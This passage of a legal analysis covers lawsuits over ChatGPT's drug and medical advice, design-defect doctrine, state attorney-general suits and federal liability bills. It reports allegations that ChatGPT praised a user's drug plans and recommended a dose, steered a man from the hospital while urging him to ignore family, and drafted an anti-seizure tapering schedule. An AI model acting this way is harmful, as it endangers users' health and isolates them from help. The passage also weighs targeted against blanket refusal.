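A 1973 California case, *Stevens v. Parke, Davis & Co.*, helps his parents answer this. A woman died after taking an antibiotic whose maker had warned doctors about a fatal side effect. The state's Supreme Court held that the company's heavy promotion of the drug could cancel out the warning. By analogy, a chatbot that praises someone's drug plans for months and then recommends a dose has undone its own warnings.

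The risk is that companies will respond by adding cautions to the end of every reply instead of putting one clear warning first, because their lawyers feel safer that way.

**Defective design.** This claim asks the question closest to the one that divides the two sides, which is whether a different chatbot would have been safer overall. In many states the plaintiff has to prove that a feasible safer design existed. California is easier on plaintiffs. They can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Or they can show that the design caused the injury, after which the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Under the second test, the jury considers:

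- how serious and how likely the harm was
- whether a safer design was feasible, and at what cost
- what disadvantages the safer design would have had for the product and its users.

Refusing was clearly feasible, because ChatGPT still refused questions about recreational drugs in April 2024. On the last factor, OpenAI could argue that a chatbot that refuses leaves people without warnings and sends some of them to worse sources. That may well be true, but there is little evidence, and under this test OpenAI has the burden of proof.

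The parents could propose a fixed software rule that stops the chatbot from giving doses for dangerous drug combinations but leaves the warnings in place. They don't need to defend a blanket refusal to win this argument, and OpenAI would struggle to name much benefit that users would lose under the narrower rule. The design claim therefore supports targeted refusal more than it supports the broader refusals the parents want the court to order.

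### Later suits over medical advice

Two more cases since May have involved ChatGPT and medicines. In Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), filed in July, former Florida pastor Scott Winters blames OpenAI and Altman for his near-fatal pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lung arteries. Tech Justice Law says ChatGPT steered him away from the hospital over several months. EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers* describes a pattern much like Nelson's. ChatGPT allegedly told Winters to see a doctor at first, then dropped that advice, suggested drug regimens and encouraged him to ignore friends and family who wanted him to get help. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT isn't designed to stand in for a health professional, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026).

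In October, the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive, and that this amounted to practising medicine without a licence.

A request for a tapering schedule is also a dosing question, but refusing it makes more sense than refusing Nelson's first question did. Someone who takes a prescribed medicine normally has a doctor who can plan a change in the dose, so "ask your doctor" is useful advice. A chatbot can also give the essential safety information briefly, without a schedule. Stopping or reducing anti-seizure medicine can cause dangerous seizures, so it should be done only under medical supervision. The allegations remain unproven, as do those in Winters's case and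 Nelson's.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix found that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of deception, for calling its products safe and trustworthy when they caused harm. Dangerous medical advice is one of the states' examples. Florida had brought a similar suit in June. A deception claim puts more pressure on a company's advertising than on its chatbot's answers, because OpenAI could reduce its risk by making more modest claims about ChatGPT without changing how the chatbot handles questions about drugs.

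### Congress

Turner-Scott's evidence to Congress, which Mathrubhumi covered in September 2026, could lead lawmakers to the wrong remedy. If they conclude from it that ChatGPT gave no warning, they would naturally require chatbots to give one, but ChatGPT's last reply to Nelson might already have met that requirement. A law that stopped chatbots from suggesting one depressant on top of another would address what went wrong more directly.

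The federal proposals closest to the issues in her lawsuit cover liability in general, not drug or medical advice. At a Senate hearing in September 2025, Senator Richard Blumenthal suggested that the law treat AI as a product, and Senator Josh Hawley wanted victims to be able to sue, according to Akin's *AI Hearings* (2025). Their No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act would remove the Section 230 defence from claims about generative AI. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced the same month, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue over defective design and inadequate warnings.

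Either bill would make a case like Turner-Scott's easier to bring, but neither sets a rule on whether OpenAI should refuse a question about kratom or answer it with a warning. Companies would have to work that out from jury verdicts.
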